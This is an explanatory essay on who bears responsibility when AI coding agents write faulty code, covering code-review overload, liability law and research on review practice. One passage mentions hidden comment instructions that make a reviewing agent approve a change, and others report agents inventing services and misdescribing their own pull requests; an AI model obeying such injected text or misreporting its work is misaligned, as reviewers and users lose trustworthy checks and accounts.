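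The example shows that an employer can assign a job nobody could do properly and leave the worker to take the blame, but not that the employer wanted someone to blame. Newspapers printed bylines and companies reviewed code long before either used AI. Doctorow criticizes employers more broadly, and Pennisi, in *Errors, Not Hallucinations*, quotes the book's advice to "switch from fighting technologies to fighting bosses". The argument about reviewers is better without a claim about motive, because a moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it.

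Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a case closer to code review. A senior engineer told Newport that features he had generated with the agent Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss would fire him if it happened again. He said that he had never had such quality problems in his career, and that the bugs were hard to spot. He had produced the features himself, so he would be responsible for them even under the kernel's rule. But the threat of being fired makes a third crash less likely only if it helps him find bugs he could not find before, or makes him use the agent less.

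Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied to Doctorow that humans were "wildly imperfect" before AI too, and that people dealt with it. This is a fair point about code review. Reviewers have always missed bugs, and few people thought the ownership rule unjust for that reason, so critics need to explain what agents have changed.

### Surrender and exploitation

Michaela Greiler, who has advised companies on code review for more than ten years, argues in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* that review used to be manageable because a meaningful change usually took longer to write than to understand. An agent can now write one in seconds, but the reviewer still needs about as long as before to work out what the change is for and what else it might affect.

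Greiler calls one result review surrender. Reviewers still believe in review but cannot keep up, so changes sit in the queue, get a superficial approval or go through unread. Reviewers may also stop asking for smaller pull requests. She says this happens in strong teams too, and even when submitters check their agents' work carefully, because a colleague still needs time to understand it. She quotes a developer who gave up and wrote on Reddit, "Since I can't stop caring, I simply removed myself."

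Her other term, review exploitation, describes unfairness between colleagues. A submitter pastes a ticket into an agent and passes on the result, so the reviewer is the first person to think seriously about whether it solves the problem. The submitter may mean no harm, since agents can outpace submitters as well as reviewers. Reviewers can feel exploited even when the submitter did check the code, because they can't reliably tell from the pull request. A senior engineering manager told Greiler that reviewers used to assume the author had thought deeply about the problem, but said, "We cannot assume that anymore."

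Greiler draws on her consulting and training work, early research, Reddit discussions and an email exchange. This evidence is enough to show that surrender and exploitation occur, but not how often. She also cites suggestive figures from two companies. Salesforce reported that its code volume had grown by about 30%, while the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests had levelled off or fallen. The company took this as a sign that reviewers could no longer engage properly with every change. Faros AI, using data from 22,000 developers, reported that developers merged about 31% more pull requests without review. The total number of pull requests also rose, so the share merged without review may have grown by less. Greiler warns that most such figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them.

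A defender of the ownership rule can reply that exploitation breaks the rule, and that the remedy is to enforce it against submitters. Surrender is harder to answer, because even conscientious submitters can produce more code than their reviewers can read, and putting an owner's name on each change doesn't give anyone more time to read it.

### Who pays for the checking

Other developers have made similar complaints in public. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In September 2025 they searched for the phrase "AI slop", which means low-quality AI output that looks competent. An AI model labelled the posts by theme, and one of the researchers then checked every label and changed 234.

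In one post, a team had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. Another reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". A third complained that colleagues were using reviewers to do their jobs, because the reviewer had to work out what was wrong with the agent's code and, in effect, write the next prompt. The programmer Simon Højberg, whom Willison (2025) quotes, made the same complaint that October, writing that reviewers had become "the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last".

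Baltes and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons. In the standard example, each herder gains by putting another cow on a shared pasture, and all of them lose when the grass runs out. Here the shared resource is reviewers' time. A submitter gets the credit for a finished feature, while other people do much of the work of checking it.

The comparison fits open-source projects well, since nobody there can stop strangers from sending in code. It fits companies less well, because managers can limit the size of pull requests or stop rewarding people for the amount of code they produce. Some developers in the study had already set their own limits and refused to review any pull request of 500 lines or more.

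The study cannot show how common these problems are. People who write "AI slop" have usually made up their minds about it, and the researchers excluded one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The posts also predate the agents of 2026. Baltes and colleagues accept that specific failures may no longer occur, but think the incentives behind them could persist.

These same frustrated developers widely endorsed the ownership rule. "It's not AI's code, it's my code," one wrote, and another quoted a company policy under which nobody could shift responsibility for a pull request to AI. They accepted that a human must own an agent's code but resented having to do the submitter's share of the work.

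Neither Greiler nor Baltes and colleagues measured blame. Their evidence is about work, so critics have to argue separately that the extra work leads to blame. A reviewer who does the submitter's checking as well as her own has less time for each and is more likely to miss a problem. If she misses one, her name is on the approval record. That makes her easy to blame, but it isn't evidence that companies blame her.

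### Reviewers compared with pilots and plant operators

Comparing a reviewer who takes the blame with Elish's operators is a good way to test how far the reviewer is a moral crumple zone. They differ most in control. The plant operators and the pilots faced accidents that had already begun, and they made them worse by shutting off pumps or pulling up the nose. A reviewer approves a change before anything has gone wrong, and could prevent the harm completely by refusing it. The pilots never had so simple a choice, but they did fly the aircraft into the stall, whereas the reviewer only let through an agent's mistake.

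She also usually has the authority to refuse, an option the operators lacked. That authority is less useful, though it still exists, when managers raise output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines, as engineers at Amazon described in a *New York Times* report that Picciano (2025) reposted as *At Amazon, Coder Jobs Have Begun to Resemble Warehouse Work*.

A diff shows the reviewer every changed line, so she seems much better informed than the Three Mile Island operators, who had no gauge for the water level in the core. But a diff leaves out whatever did not change. In the invoice example, it would show addresses going into a log. That line was dangerous because somebody had earlier let outside contractors read the log, which the diff would not show.

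What she does see can also mislead her, much as the stall warning misled the pilots when it stopped. In one post that Baltes and colleagues studied, a developer described an agent that made up external services and then wrote mocks (stand-ins for testing code without the real service) for them. The code fitted together neatly even though the services did not exist.

The pilots had also lost some of their skill by watching an autopilot fly, and developers who stop writing code may lose theirs. Dustycloud's *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* describes people who start by using an AI as a fancy autocomplete, then let agents write the code but promise to review it all, and end up mostly trusting the agents. Florian Herrengt, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a team on its fourth attempt to fix a bug. The developer who worked on the feature cannot say where its data comes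 from, so he asks Claude, and neither he nor his colleague can tell whether the long answer is true. These are personal accounts, but they describe a real difficulty, which is that a reviewer on such a team could have the whole diff and enough time to read it and still not know enough to judge the change.

A reviewer is under far less time pressure than Flight 447's pilots were. If she misses a fault in one change, her excuse is weaker than theirs because she could have spent longer on that change. Her excuse is better if the queue is so long that spending longer on every change would mean never finishing. The pilots were short of time because the aircraft was falling, whereas the reviewer's schedule was set by somebody who can explain it or change it.

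Reviewers are most like pilots in that the maker relies on them to catch the product's failures. Reviewers may be worse off, because an autopilot must give the pilot a set amount of notice, while the maker of a coding agent does not have to show that a reviewer can find its faults in the time she normally has.

Elish's operators became the public explanation for their accidents, and Doctorow's freelance writer was exposed because his byline was on the list, but few customers ever learn a code reviewer's name. When software fails, customers tend to blame the company that sold it to them. Any blame the reviewer takes is more likely to appear in an incident report or a performance review. Blaming her therefore does little to protect her employer's reputation. It may still protect the manager who set the schedule and the company that made the agent, if her employer's inquiry stops at her approval.

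The comparison therefore fits only some failures. A reviewer is a moral crumple zone if she is blamed for a fault that the diff did not reveal, or for one she missed because there was too much code for anyone to read carefully. If she approved a short change with an obvious mistake, she deserves the blame.

### If agents get better

Doctorow often combines the argument about blame with a claim that AI does poor work. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, disputes that claim, calling the lecture "highly misguided" for treating AI as autocomplete and for assuming that companies will hire people back once AI proves incompetent. Part of this criticism applies to the argument about reviewers, because when an agent installs and runs its own code, an invented library will soon cause an error unless an attacker has published one under that name.

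Even if agents generally write good code, the argument about blame can hold as long as some faults remain that a reviewer could not reasonably find and people blame her for them anyway.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 agent-written changes a month, five of them have a serious fault, and she finds four, so one gets through. Agents then become ten times as reliable, so that only one change in 200 is faulty, and her employer sends her 1,000 changes a month. She again faces five faults, but she has less time for each change and has grown used to clean code, so she finds only two and three get through. If her employer had kept her at 100 changes a month, she would have met a faulty one about every two months, and customers would have been much safer even if she missed every one.

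So better agents reduce the harm by causing fewer failures, as long as the amount of code does not grow to match. They may also make the remaining blame less fair. Agents will probably stop making obvious mistakes first, leaving the ones that are hardest to find, so a reviewer blamed for missing one would more often have a good excuse.

Bugs in compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a processor can run, are so rare that hardly anyone reads a compiler's output line by line or calls a programmer careless for missing one. If agents became that reliable, it would make little sense to blame a reviewer for failing to catch their mistakes.

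This assumes that the remaining faults are hard to find as well as rare, but a rare fault can still be obvious. A reviewer who stopped opening diffs because they had always been fine would have a poor excuse for missing an obvious fault, though Doctorow's example of airport screeners suggests that even people who keep looking will miss some.

Better AI could also make reviewing easier. One of Doctorow's examples of good automation is a tool that checks a radiologist's reading of an X-ray and prompts a second look if its result differs. A similar tool could point a code reviewer to the few lines that most need her attention. Fowler passes on another developer's advice to have agents test their work in a realistic environment before a human reviews it. If these methods work well enough, it may again be fair to expect the reviewer to find the remaining faults.

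In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph argues that automated tests and security scanners should find bugs, not reviewers, and that nobody should blame reviewers for what those tools miss. Review should instead reveal failures in the process. If a reviewer keeps noticing the same type of bug, more are probably getting past her than she catches. On this view, she should report the pattern, but fixing it takes someone who can change the tests or the way the agent works.

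## The case that the company and the tool maker should answer

If a reviewer can only report a pattern of bugs, as Glyph suggests, somebody else has to act on the report. A third position in the debate is that whoever can act should be responsible. The company chose the agent, set the pace of work and keeps the profit, and the tool maker built the agent and sells it. On this view, both should answer for what agent-written code does, and a reviewer's approval should carry less weight or disappear.

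### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Much of the reasoning goes back to the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described in a 1996 paper. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) applied them to machine learning.

She called one barrier "many hands". In a software company, no one person makes every decision, different teams write different parts, each program depends on others, and the hardware can fail. Cooper and colleagues add the people who make a machine-learning model, from those who choose its training data to those who adapt a general-purpose model to a particular job. When an agent writes the invoice page, all these people contribute to it, and nobody at the web company knows who most of them are.

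Another barrier is that people treat bugs as inevitable, though which bugs count as inevitable changes over time. Cooper and colleagues note that a better debugging tool can turn an inevitable error into a negligent one. Machine learning has also had the opposite effect, because its makers can plausibly describe some errors as part of how a statistical system works. The claim that "agents make mistakes" excuses the maker in this way, and it is also the usual reason for telling a reviewer to check everything.

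Nissenbaum's third barrier to accountability is blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part but has no intent. The last barrier is that software companies own their software without being liable for it, largely because of licence terms.

The ownership rule deals fairly well with most of this. It makes one person responsible, however many hands were involved, and it rules out "bugs happen" and "the agent did it" as excuses. But it does not address ownership without liability. It also gives the reviewer something like liability without ownership, because "you own it" gives her no rights in the code, which her employer sells.

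Nissenbaum's remedy was strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took every care. A victim then doesn't have to find out which of the many people involved made the mistake. Strict liability also gives the producer, which can do most to prevent defects, a financial reason to do so, and the producer can spread the cost through its prices or insure against it. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes further and calls liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly.

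American law has mostly gone the other way. According to Lawfare's *Bad Code*, courts have read software licences so favourably to vendors that they could disclaim almost all liability for defects. Claims that do get through usually rest on negligence. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge define the test as whether the engineer failed to exercise reasonable care, and raise the question of how it applies when a "black box" writes the code. A victim might find that the reviewer did what most reviewers do and that nobody else looked at the faulty line.

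The main argument against strict liability is that it would slow useful technology down. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that many American innovations, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone masts, had some protection from lawsuits, and that software has had the most. The European Union instead expects clear rules on compensation to encourage people to adopt AI. Neither argument addresses how a company should treat its reviewers. A decision to shield software producers for the sake of innovation would be a reason to leave some victims uncompensated, but it would hardly justify blaming an employee.

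### Taking the reviewer out

Some engineers want to relieve the reviewer because they think her check is worth little. Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now meet every goal of code review at lower cost. They can look for defects, enforce a project's style, and explain unfamiliar code to newcomers. He calls the common arrangement, in which an agent writes the code and a human must review it, a dead end because it leads to the superficial approvals that Greiler calls review surrender.

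Monperrus proposes that independent agents review the code instead. Several agents, preferably built on different models, would have to agree before a change was merged. A person would read a summary of their agreement and step in only if the agents were unsure or the change was risky. He keeps human approval for new designs, high-risk changes and regulated code "where a named human must bear legal accountability".

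Monperrus presents no new experiments, and he concedes more than his title suggests. He wants researchers to compare agents with human reviewers on changes whose defects are already known, and says that until they do, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence. A reviewing agent may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. An attacker can hide instructions in a comment that make a reviewing agent approve a change it should block, and he admits that nobody has a complete defence.

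Monperrus responds to the question of accountability by pointing out that companies already let automated gates make decisions. A test suite can stop a release, and a security scanner can reject a change, without anyone signing off on each decision. But someone wrote the test and can say what it checks, whereas nobody decided in advance how a reviewing agent would judge a particular logging line. Monperrus himself says that "the liability model must be updated" for harm that follows an agent's approval.

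His proposal could also produce a worse crumple zone than the one it removes. If the company still treats a click as ownership, it holds the person who reads the summary responsible for a change she knows less about than a reviewer who reads the diff. The proposal is fair to her only if the company accepts responsibility for the changes that agents approve, including those that should have reached a human and didn't.

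In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley gives a more general reason to care less about who approved a change. He argues that when people say a computer can never be held accountable, they mean that nobody can punish it socially. But punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and often a clumsy one. People can monitor and correct a computer far more closely than they can a colleague. If the aim is fewer bad changes, altering the agent does more good than reprimanding the reviewer, though someone with authority over the agent still has to make the alteration.

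Robert C. Martin, who wrote the influential programming guide *Clean Code*, tried working without reading his agents' code at all. In a post of 23 July 2026, which *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes in full, he said this was the only way he could benefit from the agents' speed. He relied instead on "extreme constraints", including ordinary tests, tests written as structured English sentences, and mutation testing, which deliberately breaks the code to check whether the tests fail. He had "very high confidence" in the code that met these constraints. Seemann reports that by October Martin had "walked back" on his use of them, which doesn't necessarily mean he had gone back to reading the code.

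While his practice lasted, Martin owned code he never read. He chose the agents and the constraints and could tighten either, so he controlled the process, which under Davies's law made him accountable for the result. An employed reviewer, by contrast, often reads the diff but has no control over the process.

Seemann, a Danish programmer and author, wondered how anyone could know that code was correct without reading it. But he recognized that reading had never been foolproof either, because reviewers miss things and the most common testing mistake is a test that nobody thought to write. He concluded that a process run entirely by agents would only have to beat the human one, an argument people also make about self-driving cars. He doesn't claim that it does so yet, but he sees no barrier in principle.

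Liability worries him more. Even a process with fewer defects than any human one will let some through, and a few will be serious. He imagines a judge who cannot send a language model to prison and instead sentences the developer who signed off on the release. In an earlier post on the same blog, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), he told readers, "You will be held accountable," and predicted that AI companies would say they never intended unsupervised use and that managers would say they paid someone else to be technical.

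Seemann's example is James Liang, an engineer who went to prison over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Liang's case is a poor guide to what would happen to a reviewer who misses a bug, because he helped develop the cheating software, knew what it was for, and pleaded guilty to conspiracy. An American court gave one of the company's managers a longer sentence, and Volkswagen paid billions in fines and settlements. Seemann's prediction is more convincing about what happens inside a company, where no court decides who was at fault.

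### Who pays in law

A customer who wants compensation for harm caused by agent-written code will almost always claim against the company. Her contract is with the company, not the reviewer. If she sues for negligence instead, the company usually has to pay for its employees' careless work. In many countries she could also sue the reviewer, but she would seldom have a reason to, because the company has the money and the insurance.

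The company might then try to recover the money from the reviewer. In 1957 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed such a claim against a lorry driver who had injured a fellow worker. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded with someone or acted wilfully. In German labour courts, an employee owes nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually all of it if she was grossly negligent or acted on purpose. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their work.

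The German scale makes nearly the same moral distinctions that critics of the ownership rule want companies to make. A reviewer who missed one line among thousands would probably owe little or nothing, while one who never opened the diff might owe a lot. Freelancers generally lack these protections, and their contracts may require them to cover a client's losses.

European Union law will soon put more of the cost on producers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It lists software as a product. The preamble includes AI systems and services that customers use over the internet, but excludes "mere source code", which counts as information.

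Each member state has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and some are late. Germany's parliament passed its version on 8 October. Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), which advises software sellers to act as if the new rules already applied.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, though the company may rebut the presumption.

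She does not have to prove that anyone was careless, so her claim does not depend on how thorough the review was. The company can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but that standard is objective and far stricter than asking what one reviewer could have found in forty minutes. The company cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that a third party, such as the agent's maker, also contributed to the damage.

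The directive's list of who can be liable includes manufacturers, component makers, importers, distributors and some online platforms, but not employees. A person who works alone may be on the list, because an individual who develops and sells software is a manufacturer. Januschewsky, for example, builds his own tools with Claude Code and planned to start testing an email app with outside users in mid-December. For someone in his position, "you merged it, you own it" is close to a statement of the law. He also chose the agent, set the pace and would keep any profit.

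The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, and contributing to such software does not count as putting it on the market. If a company builds a volunteer's library into a product it sells, and the library turns out to be defective, the directive makes the company liable, not the volunteer. A kernel contributor can therefore take "full responsibility" for a patch under the project's policy without being liable under the directive to people the patch injures.

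Under the directive, an individual can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless she uses it only for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss without such harm, or a breach of privacy, so the leaked addresses in the invoice example fall outside it. Those customers would turn to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which the directive leaves in place. Their claims under that law would also be against organisations, mainly the company that decided how to use their data.

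### The tool maker's share

The directive treats a coding agent as a product too, so its maker can be liable as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade article, says that a firm selling an agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for their financial losses. If an agent deleted a hobbyist's family photographs, she could claim against its maker. A company could not claim for a deleted customer database, because only individuals can claim and the data was for professional use.

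Liability is less clear when an agent writes a bad line, a reviewer approves it and the finished product injures a customer. The customer never used the agent, but she could argue that its code was a defective component of the product, since component makers are liable as well. The agent's maker would reply that it supplied a tool and the company decided what to build with it. A component maker also escapes liability if the defect is due to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions, and a prompt looks a lot like an instruction. The directive does not mention coding agents specifically, so courts will have to decide.

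Contracts govern most dealings between a tool maker and the companies that buy from it, however claims by injured customers are decided. GitHub's 2025 terms for Copilot made customers responsible for their code, including any suggestions they accepted. OpenAI's consumer terms at that time told users to check output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's last twelve months of fees. Similar terms exist outside programming. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves its client with the losses from an AI agent.

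Tool makers do accept some risks. In 2023 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, promised to defend paying Copilot customers against copyright claims over the tool's output, as long as they kept certain filters on. That promise would not help a company whose invoice page leaks addresses, but it suggests that a maker can take on a risk created by its model when customers insist.

The directive weakens terms like these in one respect, because no contract can limit what a liable company owes to the person it injured. But it does not stop a tool maker from limiting what it owes a business customer for that customer's own losses. A company that has compensated an injured person can seek a contribution under national law from others who are liable under the directive. To get one from the tool maker, it would first have to show that the tool maker is liable.

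There is a good reason to make the tool maker pay something. If the same model makes the same mistake at a thousand companies, each company sees one incident, and only the maker is well placed to notice all of them and retrain the model. But the maker usually doesn't know whether its agent is writing a recipe site or the controls of an insulin pump, while the company does. That favours making the company pay first and giving it a realistic way to recover part of the cost from the maker.

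European politicians disagree about whether to go further. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new rules that would make AI firms liable like other manufacturers. Centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided, but an ordinary logging mistake would fall well outside it.

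### What is left for the reviewer

An employed reviewer seldom risks her savings when she approves a change, because the company usually pays, but she does risk her reputation, her job and her peace of mind. Seemann makes much the same point about expensive errors that break no law, for which the worst a scapegoat can usually expect is to lose her job. Losing a job is still serious, and in most American states an employer can dismiss her without showing that she was at fault.

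Victims can already claim compensation from the reviewer's employer, so defenders of the ownership rule cannot argue that victims need a named reviewer to get it. For the same reason, critics who say that reviewers pay for agents' failures are right only in a loose sense. The dispute is mainly about how a company treats its own staff, which liability law does little to regulate once the victim has been compensated.

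Making the company pay may not help the reviewer either. A company that expects larger claims has a reason to send her fewer and shorter pull requests. It also has a reason to warn her that she will be fired for her next mistake, and the warning costs less. Strict liability determines who bears the loss but lets the company choose either response.

### If only the process is responsible

The strongest argument for keeping a reviewer's name on the change is more about explanation than money. Suppose the web company compensates its customers and tells them that its process failed, but nobody tells them why their addresses were in the log. Unless their complaints reach someone who can change the process, the company has built an accountability sink.

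Under strict liability, a company must pay regardless of fault, so it may prefer to settle quickly and say little. The directive gives claimants a right to evidence, but only after they have gone to court with a plausible case, and judges can protect trade secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that a narrow focus on who must pay overlooks much of what matters, and cites Nissenbaum among the writers who focus on answerability instead. Nissenbaum also argues for strict liability, but does not propose that companies be allowed to pay instead of explaining.

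A company can be responsible and still have to explain itself. The judgment against Airbus and Air France covered what each company had known about the sensors and what it had failed to do. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens to describe how to require such an explanation without a disaster and a trial. In his account, someone is accountable when she has an enforceable duty to explain herself to a particular audience, which can question her, judge her answers and perhaps impose a penalty. She need not have caused the harm. An organisation can give the duty to a senior officer because of her position, or because she can provide the explanation.

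For agent-written code, that officer would be whoever decides how the company uses its agents, and the audience would include the customers. The officer could explain why the agent ran with that configuration and why each reviewer had so many changes to read, and could alter both the configuration and the workload. The reviewer would still have to explain her own approval, but she would not have to answer for other people's decisions, as Davies's gate attendant does.

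## Can a reviewer check what an agent writes?

A reviewer who has to explain her approval will sometimes have to explain why she missed a fault. Whether she is also to blame depends largely on the knowledge condition, which here means whether a careful person with her time and information would have found the fault. Research on code review can't settle that for any one pull request, but it gives a fair idea of how much reviewers have to read, how much they usually miss and what help they can get.

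### Three times as much code

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change that a person merged grew by 105.9% in lines of code within a year. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and they attribute over 80% of that rise to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though they don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

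Each change is about 2.06 times as long and each developer produces 1.51 times as many changes, so each developer produces about 3.1 times as much code. If developers spend the same hours on review as before and read every line, they have about a third as much time for each line. A reviewer who used to read 400 lines in an hour, at nine seconds a line, would now have about 1,240 lines to read in that hour, at less than three seconds a line. Reading them at her old pace would take more than three hours.

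This figure is only a rough guide, because a few enormous changes can pull up an average and a reviewer doesn't need nine seconds for each line of a deleted file. A company-wide average also doesn't excuse a reviewer who had a thirty-line change to review on a quiet afternoon. To use the figure in her defence, she would have to show that her own queue had grown in the same way.

Meta's experience may also differ from that of open-source projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that earlier research on public projects found agents' pull requests were smaller than people's and touched fewer parts of the code. Reviewers on those projects are more likely to struggle with the number of pull requests than with their size.

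### Review was often thin before agents

Many reviewers approved changes without comment long before agents began writing code. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) found that 64.7% of pull requests in five large software projects had reviews without a single comment. "LGTM" stands for "looks good to me", the usual phrase for approving a change without close scrutiny.

The absence of comments is weak evidence that a reviewer was careless. A reviewer who reads a ten-line fix closely, finds nothing wrong and approves it without comment may leave the same record as one who never opens it. But when the researchers examined reviews by hand, they found that superficial ones were 3.5 times as common among reviews without comments as among those with comments. Yet developers reopened the related issues about equally often whether or not the reviewer had commented. Either the superficial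 reviews let few extra bugs through, or reopened issues are a poor way of counting them.

In an experiment at Microsoft, some reviewers left no comments on code that contained planted bugs. In October and November 2025, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 of the company's software engineers to review four short pieces of code each. Three of the pieces contained between two and four bugs. Comments were optional at first, but the researchers began requiring at least one when they saw that some engineers left none on the faulty code. The engineers may have tried less hard than usual because no product was at stake, but they also had only a few lines to read and no queue to get through.

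The best recent estimate of how many bugs reviewers find in real projects comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They searched the history of popular public projects for confirmed bugs and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Reviewers had caught 49.7% of these bugs before the merge, and people found the rest afterwards.

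The split is even partly because the researchers sampled the two groups separately and filtered them differently. They also could not count bugs that nobody has found yet, all of which got past a reviewer. The code dates from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote much of it. Still, if human review misses about half of the bugs that are eventually found, a missed bug alone is weak evidence that the reviewer was careless. Anyone accusing her of carelessness would also need to know what kind of bug it was.

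Yang and colleagues also had an AI model label whether each bug was visible in the diff itself. It labeled 46.1% of the bugs in the public projects as visible, but only 22.8% of those in two large private code collections at one company. Finding the others required knowing the project, looking at other files, or running the code. The logging line in the invoice example is of this type. If the company's figure is at all typical, a reviewer there could read every line of a diff carefully and still have no fair chance of spotting most of its bugs unless she already knew the system well.

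A company that has accepted silent approvals for years also has trouble calling one negligent the first time an agent's bug gets through. A common practice can still be careless, but then the company has been careless as well as the reviewer.

### How closely people look at agents' code

Research on how people review agents' pull requests comes mostly from public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted reviews of 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI, so 84% had no recorded human review.

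That figure is less alarming than it looks. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they could not tell a silent approval from no review. They also counted pull requests that were never merged, which a project can safely ignore. When they compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, the difference almost vanished. A human visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

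Humans probably also read some of the pull requests that have only AI reviews. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call review "closed-loop" when AI both writes and reviews a change, but warn that the term does not mean humans were absent. When a pull request has no discussion, nobody can recover the reasons for accepting it. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examines 4,762 silent pull requests by agents and had to look for those reasons in the code itself.

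Projects may also have become more careful with agents' work once it was no longer a novelty. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the roughly 14% that is normal for human-written ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking her own work. GitHub's approval rules treat her much like the author. But unlike most authors, she is reviewing code she did not write, and she knows better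 than anyone what the agent was supposed to build.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 public projects and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on agents' code than on human-written code. Only 6,519 of those conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code, and the study leaves out anyone who approved without commenting on a line. An extra round may mean closer scrutiny, or it may mean that the agent had to be told again to make the same change. In Duma and colleagues' data, about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests.

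Reviewers say they are stricter with agents. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 64.9% initially trusted AI-written changes less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they were unsure about part of a change and had no time to check it, 19.4% would block a human-written pull request, while 43.9% would block an AI-written one.

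Respondents also wanted different evidence for a colleague's change than for an AI-written one. For a colleague's change, the most common answer was tests that covered the risky behaviour. For an AI-written change, 55.2% said they needed to reason through the critical cases themselves, and only 23.8% said tests would be enough. This is sensible, because the same agent may have written the tests. But reasoning through cases is slow, and at Meta's rate of growth a reviewer would have about a third as much time per line.

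Rahman and colleagues say they recorded people's reports, not their behavior. People surveyed about reviewing also tend to describe how they review on their better days. A reviewer who intends to block every doubtful change may still approve one at six in the evening with twelve more waiting.

There is less evidence from inside companies, and much of it is also self-reported. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 who did a lot of reviewing. Among those asked how their work had changed, 71% agreed that their reviews had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now put more effort into checking that a pull request addressed the right problem.

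Interviewees gave two reasons why reviewers focused on design. AI tools fixed small faults before review, which freed reviewers to think about design, but there was also too much code to review any other way. Some interviewees described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, much as Greiler does in her account of review surrender.

This shift in reviewers' work affects what they can fairly be blamed for. If a company encourages reviewers to concentrate on design and leave the details to tools, a reviewer who misses a stray logging line has done her job as the company defined it. Few companies seem likely to put this in writing, though, and a reviewer who chose on her own to focus on higher-level questions has a weaker excuse than one whose manager asked her to.

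### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept an agent's code with too little checking because a machine wrote it. This tendency, called automation bias, can lead people to act on a wrong answer or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

An agent usually writes the description of its own pull request, and *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research showing that the description occasionally misstates what the code does. A reviewer who reads the description first will expect the diff to match it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* describes how such a mistake could spread. If an AI tool links a small visual change to the wrong issue and the submitter accepts the link, later tools will summarise the change wrongly and may assign a reviewer with the wrong expertise. An AI reviewer can also mislead people by not commenting. A developer quoted in *Automated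 Code Review In Practice* (2024), a company study, worried that colleagues would think that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

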